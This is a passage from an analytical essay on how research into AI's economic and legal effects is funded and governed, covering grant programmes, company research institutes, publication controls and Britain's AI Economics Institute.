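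The conference covered the nine challenges unevenly. Judging by the editors' summaries, only Charles Jones's study is mainly about catastrophic risk, and only Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's, which considers countries that import their AI, gives much attention to differences between countries. None of the sixteen studies is mainly about aligning advanced AI, although the draft agenda included questions about it. An agenda paper can put safety on the same level as economic growth, but which studies get done still depends on what the available economists know how to do.

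NBER guidelines do not allow policy recommendations, so the volume offers what its editors call policy frameworks. Korinek and Lockwood, for example, can calculate the best tax rate on AI systems under stated assumptions but cannot urge Congress to adopt it. This makes it easier for economists who disagree about politics to work together. The difference between a framework and a recommendation is small, however. Jones finds that the best level of spending on reducing existential risk is probably more than 1% of national output a year, and about 16% in the baseline calculation, which many readers will take as advice. The finding also depends on a judgement about how much a human life is worth, which readers tend to miss when the level is called "optimal".

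The organisers also edited a volume of 21 essays on the same subject with Daniel Susskind and Alex Pentland (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). It appeared in December 2025 as the second volume of a series intended to guide policy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, 2025). Yelizarova's proposal for a global dividend comes from this volume.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, joined by Tom Cunningham of METR, tried a much shorter format, a four-sentence statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They named large-scale job losses as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. They asked economists, policymakers and the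 heads of technology companies to study these changes without delay and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement had more than 200 signatories when the organisers released it on 13 July and nearly 2,000 two days later. The Associated Press counted 16 Nobel laureates among the initial signatories (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Reuters had counted 15 a few hours earlier (BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*, 2026).

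The signatories came from well beyond economics departments. They included OpenAI's finance chief, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, though Silicon Canals points out that they signed as individuals and not on behalf of their companies. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* also lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The economists Paul Krugman, from the political left, and Tyler Cowen, from the right, signed too.

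Axios attributes this breadth to the organisers' decision to keep the text "tight and vague". Acemoglu has said he could not have signed the first version and that he helped revise it. A longer document with specific proposals would have lost some signatories, since they want different policies.

A signature on such a text reveals little about what the signatory expects. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Any of them could have signed without changing their mind, because the statement says only that job losses "could" happen. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people think the subject is urgent, not how many expect mass unemployment. It also doesn't measure opinion among economists,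 since nobody has published how many people the organisers asked or how many refused.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reads the statement as a demand for better evidence. On that reading, its vagueness is a more serious weakness, because it includes nothing specific for economists to find out. Examples would have been easy to give. A week earlier, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo and not a signatory, had written that five common measures of exposure to AI give different results. They differ most for the jobs usually considered most at risk, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer. An agenda could include testing which of the five best predicts what happens to employment. The nine challenges paper contains many questions of this sort, but the statement does not refer to it.

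McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author and a speaker at the economics session in Puerto Rico, refused to sign for a different reason. McAfee finds the letter's last sentence clear and objects to it, because he reads it as a commitment to build rules before anyone knows what AI will do. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* argues that the harm may turn out to be small, that existing institutions may cope with it, and that some of the new rules may be mistakes. It cites signs that the job market is holding up, including low unemployment among younger workers and faster hiring at companies that adopt AI. Cochrane makes a similar point about the past and is glad that nobody tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

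They disagree with the organisers mainly about how fast institutions can react. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". McAfee agrees that the shocks might come quickly, but would prepare governments to respond when they appear. One reader of the essay replied that, after well over a decade, Congress has still not dealt with the harm that social media does to children. If governments are that slow, a plan to respond later may be useless. But they would also be slow to repeal bad rules, which gives some support to McAfee's caution.

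Historians and political scientists could study this by comparing how long governments took to deal with earlier technologies and how often they got early rules wrong. Neither side of the dispute objects to such research. McAfee published an edited version of the statement in which he replaced the calls for guardrails and steering with a call for the ability to respond quickly. He kept the call to "understand the economics of transformative AI" word for word.

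## Grants and calls for proposals

A researcher who accepts a grant may spend years on the question it funds. Funders steer research mainly through the call for proposals, the document that invites applications. It sets out which topics and applicants are eligible, how much money each project can get, how the funder will judge applications and what the winners must deliver.

Grant terms can exclude good research without mentioning it. In June 2025, after Amodei's warnings about job losses, Anthropic launched a small grant programme (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*). It offered $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of free access to its models, for empirical studies that researchers could finish within six months. It encouraged economists with strong quantitative skills to apply. Restrepo's model of wages after AGI would not have qualified, because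 it is theory. Nor would a study that followed new graduates for five years, or a lawyer's analysis of who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Anthropic probably never had to reject such work, because people rarely apply for grants whose terms rule them out.

### The awards of 2015

The Future of Life Institute published the first formal call for proposals on AI safety soon after its Puerto Rico conference, alongside the priorities list by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Nearly 300 researchers and teams requested a total of $105 million, or about $350,000 each. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced on 1 July 2015 that 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, would share about $7 million over three years.

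Elon Musk provided $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy assess the first round.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the amount of every award, and the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes each project. The table counts each award once, by the main question in its description, regardless of the lead researcher's discipline. Projects that borrow from economics or philosophy to design an AI system count as work on AI systems.

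| Main question | Awards | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing, testing or verifying AI systems | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
| Law and policy | 3 | $1,753,892 | 26% |
| Research ethics, workshops and training | 4 | $504,807 | 8% |
| Economics and work | 3 | $345,318 | 5% |
| Forecasting and research priorities | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Law and policy received a large share of the funding only because of one award, $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom to set up a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. Without it, they would have had 4% of the total. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to write a book on liability for harm caused by autonomous systems. Heather Roff, a speaker in the law session in Puerto Rico, received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean.

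The economics awards were smaller still. Two of the three went to computer scientists. Michael Wellman received $200,000 to study how AI traders could destabilise financial markets, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and work. The third went to an economist, Michael Webb of Stanford, who received $76,318, just over 1% of the money. David Parkes, another computer scientist, received $200,000 to apply mechanism design to groups of AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. Counting Parkes's project as economics would raise the subject's share of the money from 5% to 8%.

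Webb's project sought the best path for taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy. As machines take over more work, more people may need support, but taxing those who still produce something discourages the effort on which further progress depends. His application addressed economics, which was missing from the long-term half of the priorities list. Korinek and Lockwood worked on a closely related problem ten years later, and a court in California is now considering Asaro's question about liability.

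The people who wrote the list also took part in the programme. Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, and Daniel Dewey helped to run the call, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a new field, where the people who can formulate the questions are often the best qualified to answer them. The institute used 16 reviewers. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final panel meeting, thought the panel chose on quality and did not unduly favour either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. However, Open Philanthropy also funded the programme, so its assessment was not independent.

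### What went wrong with the applications

Open Philanthropy published an account of the programme's problems. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Others were confused by the 15% cap on overheads (the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration) and did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their universities.

The institute also told finalists that, based on reviewers' comments, proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This advice may have influenced the awards. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. A researcher who asks for $99,750 probably started from the threshold and fitted the research to it.

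Some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that they had decided the small budgets and long application forms made applying not worth the effort, though it never discussed the reasons with them. It thought this might partly explain why so few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. Judging by the project descriptions, only two funded projects were mainly about deep learning, and they received $141,642 in total, or 2% of the money. If Open Philanthropy was right, a hint about budgets helped to steer the programme away from the technology that turned out to matter most, even though nobody had decided it was unimportant.

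Musk required the institute to spend his money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. Some projects needed only one or two years, so the institute could not have spent the whole sum on the proposals as they stood. Open Philanthropy's money made the shorter projects possible, and some teams agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

Open Philanthropy concluded that in future it should ask people from the relevant academic field to check the application process and messages to applicants in advance. A call for lawyers or economists would need the same check from people in those fields, who know what their universities will accept and how much work an application is worth.

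### Anthropic's $200 million

The sums available to economists are now much larger. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its Economic Futures Research Fund on 10 June 2026 with few details. Anthropic published a research agenda six weeks later. The fund is nearly 600 times as large as the three economics awards of 2015 combined. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, which would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects, and will not directly fund anything below $1 million. It says it abandoned small grants because it found many of them hard to manage at once and thinks large projects will have more impact.

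Some questions require a lot of money. The fund invites long experiments in which people receive enough to live on, and researchers measure family stability, civic participation and how the recipients spend their time. Paying 500 people $20,000 a year for three years would cost $30 million, excluding any money for the researchers. At that rate, a $50,000 grant would support one person for two and a half years. Because earlier income trials were short, these experiments could provide some of the most useful evidence the fund produces. Another suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a US state would rapidly expand promising programmes for job seekers to test whether the programmes still work on a large scale.

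The minimum also changes who can take part. PhD students could apply for the earlier grants, but the new fund accepts applications only from universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments. An economist therefore needs the backing of such an institution to apply.

The questions have also changed. The 2015 priorities were largely about how AI would affect the economy and which policies might help, and Webb planned to derive the best policy from a model. Anthropic's agenda is mostly about testing remedies in practice. Its five areas are how employers introduce AI, how people retrain and find new jobs, income support for unemployment that may last, ways to give workers a stake in the growth AI brings, and public investment, including guaranteed jobs. The agenda omits liability and autonomous weapons, which had their own awards in 2015. That is understandable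 for an economics fund, but it means most of the new money is of little use to lawyers.

### When a company chooses the questions

A company can influence what the public learns about it by choosing which studies to fund, even if it never interferes in them. Anthropic's five priorities are mainly about how workers, employers and governments could adapt to AI. None is about whether AI companies should release new models more slowly, or how much market power they have. If economists choose topics that are funded, they will produce good evidence on retraining and much less on these other questions.

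The agenda includes some topics that could be awkward for Anthropic. It suggests evaluating taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge, and Anthropic might have to pay both. It would also fund experiments that randomly assign different AI systems to teams, or that compare designs developed with workers against designs imposed by managers. Such an experiment could show that a profitable product is bad for its users. Researchers may also propose topics outside the five areas.

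Many of the remedies come from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, so the company is partly paying for tests of its own proposals. This matters less if the tests are well-run randomised trials, which can show that a proposal fails. Even then, the funding is more likely to produce evidence about Anthropic's preferred policies than about policies it never considered.

The agenda's main safeguards are that outside institutions do the research and that Anthropic is looking for partners willing to publish what they learn at key milestones. Early publication makes it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. But the agenda describes willingness to publish as something Anthropic looks for in a partner, not as a right or duty of every grantee. It also doesn't name the reviewers or set rules on conflicts of interest. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page still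 listed no awards, so nobody could judge the fund by its choices.

OpenAI's terms give the company more control over publication. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited economists to apply for $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, a total of $115,000 for a year-long project. Grantees would also get access to data on how people use its products, but not to conversations. They design and analyse their studies independently, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement for the data, share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists, and coordinate publication through a company review.

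That review protects users' privacy, which is reasonable, but it is also supposed to ensure "appropriate context", a phrase vague enough to justify delaying a paper that embarrasses the company. OpenAI's list of questions covers market concentration and firms' dependence on AI platforms, which Anthropic's priorities omit. These are the subjects on which a researcher would most want to publish without the company's approval, but only the company can provide the usage data.

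Some academics have objected to the industry's growing role. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) describes an article he wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans on how AI companies increasingly shape academic research. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will lose by taking Anthropic's money. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) calls for more openness about conflicts of interest and for research that does not depend on industry. Openness helps readers judge published papers but does not reveal studies that were never done because no funder was interested, so independent money is also needed.

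### Public and philanthropic money

Independent funders can pay for research on questions that companies leave out. In November 2024, Equitable Growth (2024), an American research funder, asked for studies of market power in the "tech stack", the chain of products and services on which AI depends. It wanted to know who holds this power, what keeps competitors out, and how it affects workers and innovation. Its advisers included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler.

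Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supports people and organisations as well as studies. UCSC's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes the funder's open call for "capacity-building" work on the risks of transformative AI, meaning work that helps the field grow. The call has no closing date, and most applicants get a decision within three months. This may be more useful to someone thinking of moving into the field from law or economics than a call that opens for a few weeks and requires a finished research plan.

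The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research with public and private money. Its questions for economists concern contracts, deception and collusion. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first round had supported 60 projects in eight countries. A company that contributes to such a fund pays for research without selecting the projects itself. A public body that hopes for another donation still has a reason to avoid offending the donor, so the arrangement is not fully independent. But contributing to such a fund would be a simple way for Anthropic to answer some of the doubts about its own fund.

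### After the grant ends

Grants are good at getting people to try a new subject. About a year and a half after the 2015 projects began, Open Philanthropy reported that they had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. It believed the programme had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on safety and had made the subject more respectable, but it was unsure how large these benefits were and how much its own money had contributed to them. The paper and workshop counts also measure only what people did while the grants lasted.

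Grants can start a project more easily than they can keep people in a field. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, received $49,310 from the 2015 programme and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), this was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Webb's grant would have come to about $25,000 a year if he had spread it over three years. Sums this small cannot support a career. Anthropic's larger grants could employ whole teams, but those teams will also have to find other work when their trials end, unless universities create permanent posts for them.

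Funders could measure a grant's lasting effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, so if many more of the winners still worked on AI five years later, the grant would probably be the reason. The 2015 programme had nearly 300 applicants, enough for a rough comparison, but Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could make such a study possible by keeping reviewers' scores and asking every applicant at the start for permission to follow their later work.

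## Economists and lawyers inside AI companies and public institutes

Grants pay for researchers' time but rarely give them the evidence they most need. AI companies have data on what people ask their models to do, and their staff can use new models before anyone else. An economist who joins a company can study both the data and the new models, but the employer can decide what the economist works on, review the results before publication and close the team. University economists can publish what they like, but they depend on the data that companies release.

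Company data also have gaps. Suppose a clerk uses Claude to process invoices until the employer automates the whole job and dismisses the clerk. Anthropic's records would show that the clerk's conversations stopped, but nothing in them would connect this to the tax authority's record that the clerk's wages stopped. An economist would need both records. Because governments hold the wage records, a public institute could offer economists access that a company cannot.

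### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched The Anthropic Institute in March 2026 to study how AI will change society and publish what it learns. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the institute can use information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and will report on it candidly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, runs the institute. It combines three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use them; and Economic Research, which tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. Its staff have also started work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system.

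Anton Korinek, Zoë Hitzig and Matt Botvinick were among its first hires. Korinek leads research on how transformative AI could change the economy, and he co-directs an initiative on the same subject at the University of Virginia (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). The university post gives him another job if he falls out with the company, but it can also make it harder for readers to tell which role he is speaking in. As one of its four organisers, he helped write the economists' "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026 while employed by an AI company.

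Hitzig had just left OpenAI, resigning in February over advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig doubted that it would keep these promises as it built its advertising business. Her new job, linking economic research to model training, gives her a chance to influence a product before its release.

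Botvinick leads the legal work. Legal research is awkward for an AI company because opponents can use the results in court, as California is doing with OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks. If Anthropic's researchers concluded that developers should pay for any harm their agents cause, lawyers suing Anthropic would quote them. This may be one reason AI companies have announced more research posts for economists than for lawyers, though they may also find job losses more urgent.

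### Four research areas

In May, Anthropic (2026) published the institute's agenda, which has four areas. One of them, "Economic diffusion", covers who adopts AI, who gains from it and what happens to work. One of its less familiar questions is whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. Another is how much larger or smaller firms will become. There may be many more small firms if three people can do what once took 300, but large firms may grow and watch their workers more closely if AI makes it easier to manage knowledge centrally.

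"Threats and resilience" covers attacks that use AI and the defences against them. Researchers would study whether AI favours attackers over defenders, and whether companies and governments need a hotline like the Cold War one between Washington and Moscow. "AI systems in the wild" covers how AI affects the people and institutions that use it, including what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models. It also covers how to adapt existing law to AI agents. Anthropic suggests that naval law on abandoned ships might help lawyers decide how to treat agents that run without human oversight.

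"AI-driven R&D" covers AI that speeds up research, including research on AI. Anthropic wants to know how company leaders, boards and governments could rehearse for an intelligence explosion, and who should have the power to slow one down. Inside information matters most in this area because outsiders cannot observe how quickly a company's research is speeding up.

The agenda gives far more attention to economics than to law. Of its 35 topics, 12 come under economic diffusion, and only two are mainly about fitting AI agents into existing laws. It mentions ways of holding agents accountable but not the liability of the companies that make them. Anthropic wrote the agenda with its own staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. Outsiders can send comments, and Anthropic says it will revise the agenda in response to what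 it learns.

Some of this research is possible only inside a company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to test whether the company can apply "directed technical change", the idea that people can steer innovation towards helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he told an audience at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Outside economists have argued for such steering for years, but they cannot test it by changing how a company trains its models.

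McCrory's team also wants to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. Suppose a version of a product that takes over whole jobs would earn the company $100 million, and a version that helps workers do them would earn $90 million. If the first version costs everyone else $40 million more than the second, after counting what customers save, society is $30 million better off with the second. The economists can calculate this, but the company's executives decide whether to give up the $10 million.

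### Reporting lines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Before OpenAI had a chief economist, its economists belonged to a group called AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who led the group, left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he explains that OpenAI would break up the group, moving the economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spreading the other members among other teams.

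OpenAI (2024) assigned Chatterji to lead research on AI's economic effects and on how to distribute its benefits widely. He reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*. Lehane became known for political damage control. A manager responsible for a company's public image has more reason to worry about an alarming study than one responsible for research. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its public policy team separate from its institute, although it announced the institute and an expansion of that team together.

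OpenAI has also brought in academics part-time. It lists three "economists in residence", including Annie Liang, who with Drew Fudenberg wrote the model of a hospital with a possibly misaligned AI adviser. Three doctoral students work there as visiting researchers. The company has also chosen the first 14 projects, by 19 researchers, for the grant programme it opened in June 2026. The programme's terms require the researchers or their assistants, not OpenAI's economists, to analyse the data. This saves staff time and gives outsiders more control over the analysis.

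Google DeepMind has concentrated on the economy after AGI. In 2025 it advertised for a scientist to study how AGI would affect areas such as economics, law, health and education, as 404 Media reported in *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. In January 2026 it sought a "Chief AGI Economist" in London to work on "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources", according to Business Today (2026). In May it hired the economist Alex Imas as Director of AGI Economics. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) places him on the team of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who has long worked on AGI. Imas can ask the people who expect AGI what exactly they expect, but he may find it harder to question their assumptions than an economist at a university would.

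### Why economists left OpenAI

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economics team in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on *WIRED*. At least one other team member had left in the preceding months. Anonymous sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harm, such as job losses, and preferred positive findings. The team had recently reported, for example, that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

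OpenAI denied suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that this research covered disruption as well as benefits.

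Kwon's argument is reasonable up to a point. A company that discovers its product is putting people out of work should act. But the same argument could justify withholding the finding until the company has a response ready, and governments need the warning earlier. Expanding the team doesn't answer the accusation either, because a larger team can publish more papers and still leave out the awkward ones. However, much of the criticism comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a specific paper that OpenAI blocked.

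Brundage's account is first-hand, though it describes the situation a year earlier and he is not an economist. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's. Better publication rules would not address another of his reasons for leaving, which was that people find it hard to be impartial about an organisation when they work closely with its staff every day.

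Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is honest. Suppose a company runs ten equally good studies. Five find that AI raises hiring by 4%, and five find that it lowers hiring by 4%, so the average effect is zero. If the company publishes all five favourable studies and only one unfavourable one, readers see an average increase of about 2.7%. If companies publicly registered each study before they knew the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, readers could count the studies that were never published.

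### Is Anthropic more open?

eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive often warns about job losses. Anthropic's economists have published bleak possibilities too. In the most extreme of their scenarios for 2030, the American economy grows by 15.4% a year, but unemployment reaches 12%, and 18% among workers who do cognitive work, according to Leam (2026) in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*.

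These figures do not prove that Anthropic's economists can publish whatever they find. Warnings about AI in general fit the company's public position, and some people think they also serve its interests. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Publishing a finding that Claude in particular harms its users would better test the economists' freedom, as would publishing evidence about how fast the company is speeding up its own research. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence about that speedup out of METR's October 2026 assessment, perhaps for good commercial or security reasons, and such control limits how much the public learns from insiders' access.

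Outsiders can at least check the scenarios, because the economists published their assumptions with a tool for changing them. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights one of their results, which matches the central point of Tabarrok's own paper on redistribution. In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32.4% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Since 1.324 × 0.452 is about 0.60, workers as a group would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, but with unemployment at 12%, fewer people would share that income.

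Other economists object to the choice of question rather than the arithmetic. Leam describes the scenarios as typical of economic studies of AI, almost all of which concentrate on how much more people could produce. Few examine what the extra production would be for, even though growth is supposed to satisfy people's needs and wants. Economists outside the companies also focus on production, so working for Anthropic probably did not cause this focus, but a company that sells AI to businesses has little reason to correct it.

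### Company data without a company job

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried to give outsiders some of an insider's access by letting three groups design their own studies of how people use Claude: a Stanford lab that studies social and language technologies, an Oxford psychology lab, and METR, which Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

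The researchers wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance a person was looking for, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Software then grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, and never read the conversations themselves.

This protects users, but it makes mistakes hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations to check. Suppose 5% of conversations are about losing a job. If Claude correctly identifies 90% of these but wrongly includes 10% of the others, the study will report 14%, nearly three times the true figure (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14). Anthropic's own researchers deal with such errors by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They practised on a public collection of conversations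 instead, but it contained more casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked well there gave misleading categories with Claude's users.

The studies' results still complicate earlier research, which had suggested that people mostly keep important tasks for themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, however, people set the direction while Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but these results depend on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR found that such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study.

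The groups' contracts let Anthropic review the results on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse AI, confidential information and accuracy. They also explicitly allow the researchers to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. These terms are clearer than OpenAI's requirement that outside economists coordinate publication to ensure "appropriate context". The accuracy and confidentiality grounds could still cause disputes, since a company might call an unwelcome estimate inaccurate or the most revealing figure confidential.

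Anthropic also removed or altered some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. It published the combined data from all three projects, so others can reanalyse the categories. But Anthropic chose the partners, found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand the program. An economist who wants to study the same question every year cannot yet rely on getting the data.

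### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Governments need their own economists partly because companies supply numbers that ministers use. In November 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote that the government's figure of £400 billion for AI's economic benefits came from a report Google had commissioned. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. A government should be able to check an estimate from a company that sells AI, even though the estimate may be right.

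Britain had set up an institute for such work on 8 June. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who shared a Nobel prize with Daron Acemoglu. A director and a chief economist support him. Ministers modelled the institute on the UK AI Security Institute, which hires specialists from outside the civil service and gives them more freedom than an ordinary government office does.

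The institute provides evidence, and government departments set policy. This separation can protect the economists from having to defend a minister's decision as their own, but it allows a minister to ignore them. The government's policy priorities also limit the economists' independence by shaping the research agenda. If no department is interested in what happens when wages disappear, the institute has less reason to study it.

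The UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), gives the economists two main jobs: gathering evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy and modelling what it might do next. They will study how firms adopt AI, how it affects wages and productivity, and whether income moves from workers to the owners of capital. They will also study whether AI concentrates profits in fewer firms, a subject that Anthropic's grant priorities leave out. The economists will supplement exposure scores with evidence on how firms actually use AI.

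The institute's economists will work on the models with the Bank of England, the AI Security Institute and others. The prospectus lists several untested assumptions in existing models: how quickly and deeply firms adopt AI, how easily it replaces other inputs, how workers move between jobs, and how much more people buy when prices fall. These assumptions are among those that most affect forecasts of jobs and growth. A government institute could study them for years, while a company might stop once the work was no longer useful to its business.

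The institute also has conflicts of interest. The UK government announced it at an "AI Adoption Summit", together with more than £200 million of support for firms that use AI. In *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, ministers set the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and promote a consulting firm's estimate that AI could add up to £1 trillion to the economy over ten years. Economists who find that adoption is raising unemployment or achieving very little would have to report bad news to the ministers who employ them.

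They may not be free to tell anyone else. The government has said only that the institute will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, and has not said who will select it. OpenAI's economists complained about a similar problem. Johnson's reputation offers some protection, because the resignation of a Nobel laureate would embarrass the government. A rule requiring the institute to publish its research within a fixed time would offer more protection.

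### What companies agreed to share

Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the British government when the institute opened. They committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people use AI in Britain, including by building on data and analysis they had already published. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. None of the four committed to handing over any particular data. According to the prospectus, the institute has yet to explore access to private data on the use of AI models.

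A separate UK government agreement, the *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), covers how employers use AI. Its 37 signatories include BT, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and the British Chambers of Commerce. They promise to share combined data on their own adoption, such as what they use AI for, how they have reorganised work and how they support their staff. Microsoft signed this agreement too, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the signatories. The signatories were due to meet again after six months, in December 2026, to review progress.

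The terms let each company decide what to share, and none has to provide sensitive or proprietary information. A bank that used AI to train its staff would probably describe the programme in detail, while one that used it to halve a department might report very little. The reports could therefore show economists how adoption works in firms that are willing to discuss it, but not how common job losses are. It would be much more useful if every signatory had to answer the same questions each quarter, including how many people it hired and dismissed.

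The institute will also take over an existing data partnership with LinkedIn, which can show how demand for skills is changing. The most valuable records may be the wage and employment data held by Britain's tax authority and statistics office, and the institute will work with both to explore what they could make available. If the clerk with the invoices worked in Britain, the institute's economists would not yet be guaranteed access to either the conversations or the wage record.

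International panels have even less access to such data. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI both assess existing research. An economist or lawyer on such a panel can bring a neglected study to governments' attention, but the panel cannot assess evidence that a company has not shared.

The table compares what researchers can do under each arrangement. An outsider with no access agreement is included for comparison.

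| Arrangement | Data access | Freedom to publish | Who picks the questions | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute staff | Usage data and inside information | The company promises candid reports but controls what it releases | Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's economists | Usage data | The company reviews their work | OpenAI | OpenAI |
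| Outside economists funded by OpenAI | Approved usage data, no conversations | Through OpenAI's review | The researchers, guided by OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI or the researchers |
| Partners in Anthropic's pilot | Categories and percentages, no conversations | Free, apart from four grounds for review | The researchers | Anthropic, by refusing further access |
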